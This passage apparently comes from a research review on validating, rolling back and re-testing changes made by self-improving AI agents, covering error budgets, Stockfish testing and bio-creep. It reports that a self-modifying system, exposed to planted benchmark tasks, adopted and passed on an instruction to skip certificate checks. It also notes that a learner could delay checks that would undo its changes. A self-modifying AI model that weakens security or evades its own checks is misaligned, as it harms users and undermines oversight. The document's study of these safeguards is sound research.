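None of these results support the premise that one or a few false acceptances will ruin a chain. The simple rule beat Gao and colleagues' own rule in two of the six combinations. Single errors can still do serious damage. In Shawn's first experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 54 points under the simple rule, with a standard deviation of 30 across five runs, because harmful edits caused large drops in some of them. Under the betting test, it gained 74 points, with a standard deviation of 4.

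However, these experiments mostly exclude errors that would end the chain of self-improvement. A wrong integration setting can't disable the evaluator, and a loss of 0.10 in a simulation can't prevent later gains. The experiments are good evidence that the chain can survive ordinary errors and that avoiding them often isn't worth a large sacrifice. They provide no estimate of how often the rare, chain-ending errors occur or how much harm they do.

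### Gains that add up, and a ceiling

A guarantee that each change is better than no change doesn't determine how far the chain of changes will get. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee about the size of the gains. A harness is the editable material around the language model.

Their validation rule has two parts, because an edit that fixes failures may also break tasks that used to work. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the part of the overall gain that comes from tasks it failed, and D the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks it solved. Then

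true gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The rule accepts a candidate if its measured L is large enough, its measured D is below a cap, and the difference remains positive after subtracting the possible measurement errors. If the agent fails half its tasks and the cap on D is 4 points, the edit must contribute more than 2 points on failed tasks, before allowing for measurement error.

This positive remainder is a certified minimum gain. If the error probabilities of all the tests add up to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the total improvement is at least the sum of the certified gains. The proof again doesn't require the steps to be independent. However, Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which the agent makes a genuine improvement and then finds no more.

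The rule stops working before the agent is perfect. It treats the full permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss, so it can accept nothing once the agent's expected score reaches

1 − (1 − Z) × (cap on D) − (measurement error).

Suppose every task is either solved or failed, the cap is 5 points, and the measurement error is 2 points. The ceiling is then a success rate of about 93 percent, because above it the remaining failures are too few to outweigh the losses the rule must allow for.

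This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that subtracts the losses measured for each candidate, and it can accept improvements above the first rule's ceiling. The number of test runs then becomes the limit. Let u be the gap between the agent's expected score and a perfect one. Any procedure that rarely accepts a bad candidate and accepts a good one at least half the time will, in some cases, need at least Z/(10u) test runs on average. With Z fixed, this minimum doubles each time the gap halves.

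An experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, suggests that agents can run short of evidence well before they are nearly perfect. Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications and validated them on 48 tasks. In a separate audit with repeated runs, 95 of the 288 appeared to meet the target, but the validation rule had accepted only two. The audit figures are also noisy, so some of the 95 probably didn't meet it. But further runs of one rejected modification supported a true gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. In validation, its estimated contribution on failed tasks was 14.6 points, well above the required 5, but with only 48 tasks the lower confidence limit was 3.8.

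### A certified agent and its missing proof

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built an error budget into a working coding agent. The base model stays frozen, but the agent can edit its harness and adjust a small component that chooses among strategy instructions. A separate controller compares the old and new versions on the same tasks, then records each decision and the share of the budget that decision used.

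The controller uses a different schedule, whose levels are proportional to 1/(k × log²(k + 1)) and fall more slowly late in the chain. Such schedules are easy to get wrong, and Sengupta notes that one obvious choice of constant would use 1.69 times the intended budget and silently break the guarantee.

Sengupta takes each statistical component from published work but doesn't prove that the combination is safe. Most of the underlying theorems assume that the tasks and the evaluator are independent of the learner, but this agent's changes influence the data used to judge it. The acceptance rule subtracts an allowance for that influence, but the allowance depends on a sensitivity constant that Sengupta sets by hand and can't reliably estimate while the agent runs. The rule also accepts changes whose lower confidence limit is slightly negative, so it doesn't guarantee that every accepted change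 is an improvement.

The experiments don't test the budget on harness edits either. A round of the acceptance test that uses the budget took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for the system's other controllers combined, so Sengupta switched it off in the full system. When the test ran alone on 52 coding tasks, it accepted no edits, which left the configuration effectively the same as the control run's. That run still solved 36 tasks, while the control run solved 29. Luck alone therefore produced a seven-task difference, larger than the five-task gain that Sengupta attributes to the full system, which solved 34. Sengupta acknowledges that single runs can't settle whether such a gain is real.

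The chain is therefore limited by evidence rather than risk. A designer can hold the total risk at 5 percent forever, but doing so requires fresh tasks, and the smallest improvement the system can still recognize depends on how many are available. Once the gains on one objective are too small to confirm, the system can continue only by moving to harder tasks or a new evaluator. Either move needs its own argument, because a certificate issued under the old evaluator doesn't cover its replacement.

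## Rollback: what undoing a change restores and what it does not

A designer who can't gather that much evidence can let some bad changes through and plan to undo them later. *Rollback* means restoring an earlier version of the system or of one of its parts. In the running example, restoring the previous instructions would remove the useless line about working with care. How much a rollback repairs depends on whether the old version still exists, whether restoring it brings back the old behavior, and what the bad change did while it was in use.

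### Stored copies and rewritten ones

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) define a measure for each of these. They work at Uniphore, a company whose platform reads the records of deployed agents, drafts changes to them and releases the changes that pass an automated check. *Re-approval* is 0 if the platform kept the old version and can write it back. It is 1 if the old version is gone, for example because someone trained a model further without saving its earlier weights. In that case, the system has to generate an undo, which has to pass the same acceptance test that the error passed.

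*Restoration fidelity* is the share of a fixed set of tasks whose pass-or-fail outcome is the same after the undo as before the change. *Blast radius* is the share of tasks whose outcome was different while the change was in use. Since an agent can get different results on the same task, Wang and Qi also ran the unchanged agent twice to see how much these numbers vary by chance.

One study tested edits to the prompt of an agent that serves simulated airline customers and updates a booking database. On 20 test tasks, two runs of the unchanged agent agreed 95 percent of the time. After an edit and a rollback from a stored copy, the agent also agreed with the original 95 percent of the time, with a confidence interval on the difference of about 4 points either way. This is expected because the restored prompt is identical to the original, but it provides a baseline for judging the alternative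 to restoring a stored copy.

To test undoing a change without the stored copy, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and had the program that proposes edits write an undo. The three undos it wrote matched the original agent's outcomes on 75, 83 and 90 percent of tasks. Random variation alone would have left 98 percent matching, so the undos fell short by 16 points on average, with a confidence interval from 7 to 27. The comparison with the stored copy isn't exact, because these runs used 30 training tasks instead of the 20 test tasks. The three undos were also close variants of one another, so the result covers only one kind of undo.

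The acceptance test refused all three. They had scored 5 to 10 points below the original agent, a gap that Wang and Qi consider too small to be statistically significant. A system without a stored copy can therefore get stuck with a bad change even after finding it, because a noisy test may reject the change that would undo it. A stricter test makes this more likely. On the error-budget schedule, an undo that gains one task in 50 would need about 9,500 fresh tasks if it were the tenth candidate, while restoring a stored copy needs none.

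This kind of lock-in is mostly avoidable. Wang and Qi's platform keeps the old version of every prompt, tool definition, skill and set of weights. They let a change go live without human approval only if the old version exists and someone has measured how well the automated judge agrees with a trusted reference. They added the second condition because one of their judges sometimes gave the same score whatever it was shown.

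### What the change has already done

To measure how many tasks an accepted edit affects, Wang and Qi ran three accepted edits on all 50 airline tasks. The edits changed the outcomes of 24, 28 and 24 percent of tasks. Subtracting the roughly 8 percent that change by chance leaves an average of about 17 percent, with a confidence interval from 8 to 27 percent. Across the three edits, 20 tasks went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average success rate fell by just over one percentage point.

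In a real deployment, these edits would have changed the result for about one customer in six, even though they did almost no harm on average. Restoring the earlier prompt would not change the results those customers had already received. The one-in-six figure comes from three prompt edits in one simulated setting. Wang and Qi did not test changes to tools, skills or weights, and did not run the experiments on live agents.

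Restoring an airline agent's old prompt can't reverse any refund the agent has issued or booking it has canceled. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes limiting such damage with a canary deployment, in which a new version first handles only a small part of the work. Lonkar has not tried the proposal on a working agent.

How much a canary deployment limits the effects of a bad change depends on whether people discover the error after a certain time or after the new version has handled a certain number of tasks. Suppose a change alters 17 percent of outcomes and complaints take a week to arrive, during which the system handles 1,000 tasks. Full deployment alters 170 outcomes, while a canary that gives the new version 5 percent of the tasks alters eight or nine. But if the new version must handle 1,000 tasks before anyone notices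 the problem, the canary also alters 170 outcomes, over a longer period.

Undoing an action can itself do harm. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that retraces the arm's recent motion when a task seems about to fail. Retracing may leave objects where the arm pushed them, or push them further. The controller must also retrace the motion the arm achieved rather than the motion commanded, because a blocked arm would otherwise reverse a movement that never happened. A software agent could make the same mistake if it reversed transactions from a list of those it intended rather than those it completed.

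### Material derived from the error

Effects can also stay inside the system as inherited instructions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own procedure for improvement. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

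Nobody rolled the system back in this experiment, but restoring a version from before the instruction would have removed it. Replacing the bad benchmark did not, because the system had already derived the instruction from it. Similarly, if an agent takes notes under a bad instruction, or a team trains a model on the agent's output from that period, deleting the instruction does not change the notes or the model's weights.

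A full repair therefore requires a record of what the system derived from what. Wang and Qi's platform keeps part of this record, because it can trace each deployed change to the evidence used to admit it. There is little evidence so far of complete repairs. One survey that Pu and colleagues review found few cases where a system repaired an inherited fault and then kept improving.

### When later changes depend on the bad one

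Wang and Qi undid one edit at a time, with nothing built on top of it. In a long chain, other changes have usually followed by the time anyone finds the error. Suppose the agent in the running example solves 25 of its 50 tasks on average and then accepts five changes:

1. An instruction to run tests before submitting gains two tasks.
2. An instruction to summarize every file before starting work loses three tasks, because the agent runs out of time.
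3. A better search tool gains two tasks.
4. A tool that uses the summaries to choose which files to edit gains two tasks.
5. A clearer format for answers gains one task.

The agent now solves 29 tasks on average, and someone discovers that change 2 was a mistake. Without the summaries, the tool from change 4 picks the wrong files, so the agent solves four fewer tasks than it would without the tool.

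| Action | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 29 | The agent still spends time on summaries |
| Remove change 2 alone | 26 | The tool from change 4 stops working properly |
| Return to the version before change 2 | 27 | Changes 3, 4 and 5 are gone |
| Remove changes 2 and 4 | 30 | Someone has to know that change 4 needs change 2 |

Removing change 2 alone is the most obvious repair, but it gives the worst result. It would have raised the score to 32 if change 4 hadn't depended on the summaries. This kind of dependence can also make it better to keep a change that was accepted by mistake. If the file-choosing tool had let the agent solve six more tasks instead of two, the agent would solve 33 with every change in place and at most 30 without the summaries.

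The team has to estimate these averages from noisy scores. Under the assumptions used for the error-budget table, it takes about 480 tasks to distinguish 29 from 26 reliably, and about 4,300 to distinguish 30 from 29. Trying every combination also becomes impractical as the number of later changes grows. Once change 2 is removed, the three later changes can be kept or dropped in eight ways, but 20 later changes would give about a million combinations.

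Returning to the version before the error avoids the problem of dependence, but it loses more with every good change made since. In the earlier example of a chain with mixed results, an accepted change gained 0.7 points on average and an error lost two. A full return is then worthwhile only if no more than two changes have followed the error, because undoing three would lose 2.1 points to recover two. The team could reapply the later changes one by one, but each would then be added to a different base from the one on which it passed its test.

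Errors that a team finds but doesn't remove still count toward u, the unrepaired share in the formula (1 − eu)ⁿ. Suppose later evaluations find 95 percent of all errors, but the team removes only 80 percent of those. Then u is 24 percent instead of 5 percent. With an error rate e of 1 percent, the chance of at least one permanent error reaches one half after 289 changes instead of 1,386. These figures somewhat exaggerate the danger, because the errors a team chooses to keep are likely to be mild. An error that threatens to ruin the system is worth removing even if that means losing many later gains.

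### Undoing as part of the method

Some designs treat every accepted change as provisional. The *success-story algorithm* in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) keeps a change only as long as the learner has been earning reward faster since making it. The learner runs only once, without resets. Before it changes any part of its policy, it saves the old part on top of a stack.

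At each check, the learner looks at the latest group of changes and compares its reward per unit of time since they began with the same rate measured from the group before. If the more recent rate isn't higher, the learner restores the saved parts and moves down to the next group. Let R(t) be the total reward up to the present time t, and let t₁ < t₂ < … < tᵥ be the starting times of the groups that survive. After every check,

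R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(tᵥ))/(t − tᵥ).

Suppose the learner made changes at steps 40 and 70, and had earned 20 units of reward by step 40, 50 by step 70 and 74 by step 100. At step 100, its average reward per step is 0.74 since the start, 0.90 since step 40 and 0.80 since step 70. The average since step 70 is lower than the average since step 40, so the learner undoes the changes it made at step 70. It keeps those from step 40 because 0.90 is higher than 0.74.

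The learner always removes later changes before earlier ones, so it never keeps a change after removing one it depends on. In the five-change example, it could remove the summaries only by also removing the search tool and the answer format. But an early change also gets credit for any later ones it made possible, as it should when the summaries turn out to support a very good tool.

This algorithm's weakness is that the learner has only one history to use, so it can't separate the effect of its changes from shifts in task difficulty. Suppose the learner had earned 38 units by step 70 instead of 50, and still 74 by step 100. The rates would be 0.74, 0.90 and 1.20, and both groups of changes would survive. But the changes at step 40 might have done harm while the tasks happened to get easier. The algorithm may also undo a good change when the tasks get harder. An acceptance test can separate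 the two causes by running both versions on the same tasks.

In experiments by Schmidhuber and colleagues, the algorithm cut the total steps a learner needed to find goals in a maze from 1.82 million to 873,000. The number of goals rose from four to seven, and the learner adjusted its search after each success. At the end, 63 changes were in force, compared with 996 in the learner that never undid any. Schmidhuber and colleagues conclude that about 6 percent of changes survived. The other 94 percent were not necessarily mistakes when the learner made them, because the stack removes good changes along with bad ones and the tasks kept changing.

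One of the undone changes shows that an improvement can become harmful later. After finding the fifth goal, the learner had adapted so closely to the shortest solution that it was poorly prepared to find the sixth. Too much time passed without reward, so the algorithm undid the adjustment, and the search for the sixth goal went faster. The algorithm also made the learner less sensitive to the size of its adjustments. The learner solved every task at every size tried, whereas without the algorithm only small adjustments worked when it carried its experience from one set of goals to the next.

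Schmidhuber and colleagues don't claim that reward will keep rising or that the learner will find the best policy. Even a learner that never changes satisfies the criterion. The learner can also control when the checks take place. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as an advantage, since the learner can wait until its reward statistics are reliable. But the learner could also put off a check that would undo its changes.

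### Small changes, removable parts and archives

Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, are skeptical of proof in advance, partly because a system could perfectly optimize a utility function that was wrong from the start. They propose systems that learn from experience which of their changes to keep. Steunebrink (2017), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, says such changes should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. The system stores its knowledge in very small pieces, which experience confirms or refutes. In another set of slides, Steunebrink shields the controller from self-modification.

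Small additions are easy to remove, since less is likely to depend on any one of them, but they are also hard to judge. If six small changes each lose half a task in 50, detecting any one of them takes about 36 times as many test tasks as detecting a single change that loses three tasks in 50. Steunebrink names a working system of this type, AERA, but gives no figures for how many bad changes it removes.

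*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with removable components that searches for better programs and revises its own search methods along the way. Each component declares what it needs from the others. Withdrawing a component restores the one it replaced but keeps the programs and records gathered in the meantime. The agent withdrew changes on 12 of 21 tasks. On one of them, it restored an earlier version of a component and kept the candidate programs and diagnostic tools it had acquired while using the replacement.

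On another task, the agent had introduced a rule that worked backwards and kept the five weakest programs. It found the fault in the component's history, corrected the rule and revived a discarded program, from which the eventual winner descended. Correcting the rule would have achieved less if the agent hadn't also saved the discarded programs. Ahmed and colleagues did not run a version without withdrawals, so their results don't show how much withdrawal contributed. Declared dependencies may also omit some real ones, for example when an instruction makes sense only if the summaries exist.

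The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lets a new line of agents avoid a bad change without deleting it. In the five-change example, a new line could start from the version before change 2 while the old line continues, so nobody has to decide immediately which is better. The new line starts without the search tool and the answer format, though it may develop them again. But high-scoring versions are more likely to be chosen as parents, and the version with the error solves 29 tasks while the older one solves 27, so most new agents would probably descend from the version with the error. If the error was introduced before the lines separated, every line contains it.

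All these designs roll back a change only after something has signaled an error. For the success-story algorithm, the signal is a slowdown in reward. For the Organon agent, it comes from measurements of the agent's own search. A stored copy of the old instructions does not help while nobody suspects the useless line.

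## Re-testing accepted changes: when a second measurement finds what the first missed

A *re-test* is a deliberate new measurement of a change that the system has already accepted, and it can supply the signal that a rollback needs. Suppose the agent in the running example re-tests its line about working with care. It runs its 50 tasks again with and without the line, and keeps the line only if the version with it scores higher. The line's original three-task lead came from luck, which doesn't carry over to new runs. The line has a 44 percent chance of passing again, so a single re-test is more likely than not to remove it.

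### What two tests have in common

If each re-test misses half of the bad changes and the misses are independent, three re-tests leave 12.5 percent of the bad changes undetected, and ten leave about 0.1 percent.

Tests of the same system are rarely that independent. Suppose 20 percent of the bad changes do a kind of harm that none of the tests measure. Each re-test still finds half of the others, so the share left after three is

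0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5³ = 0.30.

This share is u in the formula (1 − eu)ⁿ, which gives the chance of having no permanent error after n changes. With an error rate e of 1 percent, the chance of a permanent error reaches one half after about 554 changes if the misses are independent, but after 231 if the tests share the blind spot. With a shared blind spot, further re-tests can raise the number of changes to at most about 346.

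Running the same 50 tasks again can reveal that a change passed because of luck in execution, but not that it passed because of which tasks were selected. Suppose six of the 50 involve faulty dates, and the agent adds an instruction to check date handling first. The instruction will pass every repetition, even if such faults are rare elsewhere and the check wastes time on other tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra runs reduce execution noise, but only independent tasks increase the sample size.

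The tasks must also be fresh, as they must for an error budget. Wei and colleagues consider a system that compares up to K candidates in each of T rounds, using m fresh tasks per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true change in average loss is at most its measured change plus

√(2 ln(KT/δ) / m).

With one candidate per round, 100 rounds and δ = 5 percent, reducing this margin to 10 percentage points takes about 1,500 tasks per round. If the system reuses tasks, neither keeping them secret nor correcting for the number of comparisons restores the guarantee. Wei and colleagues name two recent systems that reuse tasks during the search. HarnessBank screens candidates on its training tasks before a separate final test, and Self-Harness reuses one held-out set for its regression checks.

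Fresh tasks don't help when the objective is wrong, as it was for the agent that stopped asking before overwriting files. A re-test can expose this harm only by measuring something else, such as lost files. Suppose one of the three re-tests in the calculation above uses a different measure that also finds half of the changes in the blind spot. The share left then falls from 30 to 20 percent. Repeating the old test could not quite achieve this, however many times it was run.

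### Which version to compare with

Comparing a new version with the last one shows whether the latest change helped, but it can miss a slow decline. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved at least one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

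In one simulation, each proposed update made either sensitivity or specificity 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. Each update was within the allowed margin, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each proposal only with the last approved version approved about nine updates over 200 rounds. Specificity fell from 78.7 to 71.9 percent and sensitivity from 78.8 to 71.5 percent. Drug researchers call this pattern *bio-creep*, and it can occur when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one before.

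Another policy required each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. It approved about one update and finished at 78.1 and 77.8 percent. The margin still allowed a small loss, but it did not reset after each approval.

The policy makes these comparisons from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first failure. An unacceptable update is approved only if it passes the test against the first version for which it is unacceptable. The probability of that is at most the level of a single test, so the policy doesn't have to make each test stricter as the number of versions grows.

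In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives specificity in percent, and sensitivity was nearly the same. Feng and colleagues use the average over time to measure a policy's utility.

| Version used for comparison | Final value with steadily worsening proposals | Average over time with alternating proposals |
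|---|---|---|
| Last approved | 71.9 | 79.0 |
| First | 77.8 | 76.5 |
| Every approved version | 78.1 | 78.6 |
| None (no updates) | 78.7 | 69.7 |

Comparing updates with the first version protected well against the steady decline but worked badly when proposals alternated. Once the software had improved well beyond its first version, updates could undo much of that progress and still pass. The policy approved about 42 updates, including an average of 6.3 bad ones in the worst 15-round window.

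The last-version policy had the highest utility with alternating proposals, but only by 0.4 points. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to a less strict significance level rather than to its reference. The policy that compared updates with every version had to keep its expected number of bad approvals within a limit, so it needed more evidence to approve each update. In another simulation, where every proposal raised both measures by 4 points, approving everything without a test worked best. The best reference therefore depends partly on the proposals, and a designer may not know in advance what they will be like.

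Feng and colleagues' stricter policies limit errors only within a moving window of 15 rounds. They found that limiting errors over an unlimited period would reduce utility too much, and suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years. Their policies also rely on the ranking of the versions staying fairly constant. When the simulated patients changed so that the ranking kept reversing, the policy that made comparisons with every version finished at 63.2 percent specificity, compared with 77.2 percent for the original software. Feng's later method, which continually reweights all the versions, is better suited to such changes.

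Losses can accumulate in the same way in agents. Wei and colleagues show that if each accepted change may lower performance on an old group of tasks by up to a fixed allowance, the total loss is guaranteed only to stay within the sum of the allowances. With an allowance of one point, 20 changes could lower performance by 20 points without breaking the rule.

### Tasks that earlier versions solved

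Comparing a candidate agent with every earlier version takes a lot of compute. By the hundredth change, the system would have to run about a hundred old agents on each new set of tasks. It can instead keep a *protected set*, a collection of tasks that earlier versions solved, and check whether the candidate still solves them. If the system also keeps the old scores, the standard of comparison stays fixed as the agent changes.

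In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested such a set with agents that write rules for themselves after a failure. Before a rule becomes permanent, the system usually replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones with the rule in force. The rule must raise the score that prompted it by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no score in any replayed session may fall by that much.

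Across 16 runs on three benchmarks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the system kept 1,244. Replays led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of these (55 percent), the rule improved the failure it was written for but made a protected case worse. A system that tested each rule only on the original failure would have accepted all 211. One rule lowered the task-completion score on a protected case by 0.60.

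Agents with this system had higher average scores than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Tayebati and colleagues did not run agents that adopted every rule immediately, so the experiment doesn't show how much the protected cases contributed to the gain.

Some of the 211 rejections may also be due to chance, because a task can enter the protected set through a lucky success. The incumbent in the running example solved 25 tasks, including 11 that it solves only half the time. If all 25 became protected, the unchanged agent would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of solving them all again. Even a check of two randomly chosen protected tasks would reject it 39 percent of the time. If a task had to be solved ten times in a row before it became protected, an unchanged agent would pass the full set about 99 percent of the time. Tayebati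 and colleagues use graded scores instead of simple success, so these percentages don't apply to their system, but they did not measure how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

Their system also re-tests all the accepted rules together, because rules that are harmless individually may conflict. It replays the stored cases with the full set of rules and raises an alarm if any score drops by at least 0.05. In one of the five runs with detailed records, this check missed a decline. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna started 1.7 points ahead of the unmodified agent but was 1.6 points behind it in the last quarter of the run. Meanwhile, its average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70, all of which had passed their individual tests.

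Tayebati and colleagues give three reasons why the replay missed the loss. The stored cases covered only part of the agent's work, the loss was spread over many tasks and did not reach 0.05 on any of them, and a replay may not reproduce what the agent retrieves from a large collection of rules during live work. A fixed reference prevents bio-creep only on the tasks it includes, and only when the loss is large enough to cross the threshold.

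### A long chain of chess patches

Stockfish, a free chess engine, has a much longer record of accepted changes. People write its patches, so it isn't a self-improving system, but each accepted patch becomes part of the version that the next one has to beat. Fishtest, a public testing system, runs the test games on volunteers' computers.

Fishtest measures patches in Elo, the scale used to rate chess players. A lead of 2 Elo means an expected score of about 50.3 percent, so a single patch usually makes very little difference. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes the system's sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough. With bounds of 0 and 2 Elo, the test calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the patch gained 2 Elo than if it gained nothing. It accepts the patch if this ratio reaches 19 and rejects it if the ratio falls to 1/19.

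These limits correspond to an error rate of 5 percent in each direction, according to the forum thread *SPRT questions*. In another thread, *Usage sprt / cutechess-cli*, a participant simulated 100,000 tests of a patch whose true gain was exactly at the lower bound, and 4.93 percent passed. In simulation, therefore, the test has about the intended error rate.

A patch meant to strengthen the chess engine Stockfish has to pass two tests, first in short games and then in long ones. The forum thread *Stockfish* reproduces the log of a patch from May 2025, whose measured gain was 3.4 Elo in 31,648 short games but only 1.2 Elo in 177,720 long ones. The long games re-test the patch on fresh data. A smaller gain would be expected because the patch was selected for its good result in the short games, although it may also have helped less in long games.

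Patches that simplify the code face an easier test, which checks only that they don't make the engine much weaker, with bounds of −1.75 and 0.25. The approximate chances of passing below assume that the test's running total behaves like a random walk and that a patch has the same effect in short and long games. Effects are in normalized Elo, the unit Fishtest uses for its bounds.

| True effect of the patch | Passes both tests for a gain | Passes one test for a simplification |
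|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 | 2 in a million | 32% |
| No effect | 0.06% | 90% |
| Gains 1 | 9% | 99% |
| Gains 2 | 77% | Nearly 100% |

The two tests for a gain accept very few bad patches, but they also reject most patches that gain only 1 normalized Elo. The test for simplifications allows bio-creep, the accumulation of small accepted losses. A simplification that loses 0.5 normalized Elo passes about 68 percent of the time, and a hundred accepted patches of this kind would together lose about 50. That is roughly half of the engine's usual gain between major releases, which is about 45 ordinary Elo, or a little over 100 normalized Elo.

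The developers therefore also measure the combined effect of the patches by playing the current version against an older release. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025) quotes two successive measurements of this kind on a single processor core, with leads over Stockfish 17 of 32 Elo and then 44.8 ± 1.3 Elo. The release notes for Stockfish 17, 18 and 19 report gains of up to 46, 46 and 44 Elo over the previous major release. An intermediate version, Stockfish 17.1, gained up to 20 Elo. If simplifications have weakened the engine, other patches have more than made up for it.

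Such a measurement can show that something has gone wrong without showing which patch is responsible. Next Chess Move (*Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, 2026) plays each development version 20,000 times against the much older Stockfish 14. If results vary as much as in the long-game test above, 20,000 games would measure a difference to within about 2.3 Elo either way, so a patch that loses 1 Elo would not stand out. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026) plays 3,000 games between the latest release and a development version, with 30 minutes on each player's clock. These are too few games to detect small differences, but their length could reveal a fault that does not appear in faster games.

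Developers also caught a false acceptance without playing more games. In May 2026, they withdrew a patch because one of them checked the records and found that the two test results offered in its support were for different versions of the code. The version they had adopted had passed the long-game test for simplifications but failed the short-game one. Checking records takes less computation than playing hundreds of thousands of games, and it doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

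Chess is an unusually favorable case for re-testing. The objective is to win games, so a patch is unlikely to raise the score while making the engine worse at what people want from it. New games require only computing time, and old releases still run. The patches can't change the rules of chess or the way Fishtest counts wins. An agent that writes software or answers customers has none of these advantages to the same degree.

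### Good changes that a re-test removes

Re-tests also wrongly reject some good changes. If each re-test rejects 5 percent of the good changes that reach it, about 60 of every 100 would remain after ten independent re-tests.

The value of another re-test depends on how many bad changes remain. Suppose a system has accepted 100 good changes that gain one point each and ten bad ones that lose two points each. Each re-test finds half of the remaining bad changes and wrongly removes 5 percent of the good ones.

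| Pass | Bad changes removed | Good changes removed | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | +5 points |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.75 | +0.25 points |
| 3 | 1.25 | 4.5 | −2 points |

The third pass does more harm than good. If the re-test cannot detect two of the ten bad changes, the second pass already loses 0.75 points, because it keeps removing good changes while missing the worst remaining errors.

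The test in the running example does much worse than this, since it rejects 44 percent of edits that truly gain a task. In an earlier example, about seven in ten accepted edits each lost a task and the other three each gained one, for a net loss of four tasks. Re-testing each edit once leaves an average of 2.3 harmful edits and 1.7 good ones, which reduces the net loss to 0.6 tasks. A second re-test leaves 0.7 harmful edits and 0.9 good ones, a net gain of almost 0.2 tasks, but by then about two of the three good edits have been discarded.

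A system can avoid much of this waste by adding new measurements to the old ones instead of deciding each pass from that pass's data alone. Both kinds of error then become rarer as the evidence grows. Small effects still need far more measurements than large ones, as *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) also shows for noisy evaluations. The system should leave out the measurement that led to acceptance, or correct it for the winner's curse.

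The effect of re-testing also depends on how the system handles unclear results. If it removes a change only when the evidence shows harm, it loses few good changes but can keep useless ones indefinitely, such as the line about working with care. Requiring fresh evidence of benefit for every change removes most of the useless ones, along with many small improvements. This stricter rule makes more sense for changes that remain a burden for as long as they are kept, such as the growing collection of rules on AppWorld.

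### When repeated evaluation slows progress

Researchers have proved theorems about a similar choice in evolutionary algorithms, which alter a candidate solution at random and keep the altered copy if it scores at least as well. When scores are noisy, the algorithm can either store the current solution's score or measure it again at every comparison. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) notes that measuring again should intuitively smooth out the noise, but also that it takes more evaluations and had not been shown to help.

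Antipov and Doerr (2024) prove in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* that re-testing can be very harmful. They study the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps one current solution and makes one altered copy of it at a time. The problem, LeadingOnes, is to turn a string of n zeros and ones into all ones. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. With probability q, noise flips one randomly chosen digit before the string is scored.

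If the algorithm alters one digit at a time and stores its scores, the expected number of steps to reach and correctly score the solution is at most

(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)² + 3q / (2(1 − q)).

For any fixed q below 1, this limit grows with n², as it does without noise. With n = 100 and noise in half of all evaluations, the limit is about 60,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for q = 0. An algorithm that measures its current solution again at every step is efficient only if the noise rate is at most on the order of (log n)/n², or roughly one evaluation in 2,000 for n = 100.

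The reason is that a new measurement is riskier for a good solution. Suppose the first 50 of 100 digits are ones and noise affects half of all evaluations. Each new measurement then has a 25 percent chance of flipping one of those ones and giving the solution too low a score, and a worse copy can replace it. If the algorithm stores the score instead, the solution doesn't face this risk at every step. Noise can still give a copy too high a score, but only by flipping the right digit. The algorithm repairs that error when it finds a copy whose true score reaches the stored one.

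Something similar can happen in the running example, where the log gives the incumbent a score of 28 although its true average is 25. If the agent keeps that score as the standard, an edit with no effect beats it about 7 percent of the time, an edit that gains a task 14 percent, and one that loses a task 3 percent. If the agent reruns the incumbent for each comparison, those rates rise to 44, 56 and 33 percent. The inflated score accidentally makes the acceptance test stricter, so good edits are about five times as likely to pass as harmful ones, instead of less than twice as likely.

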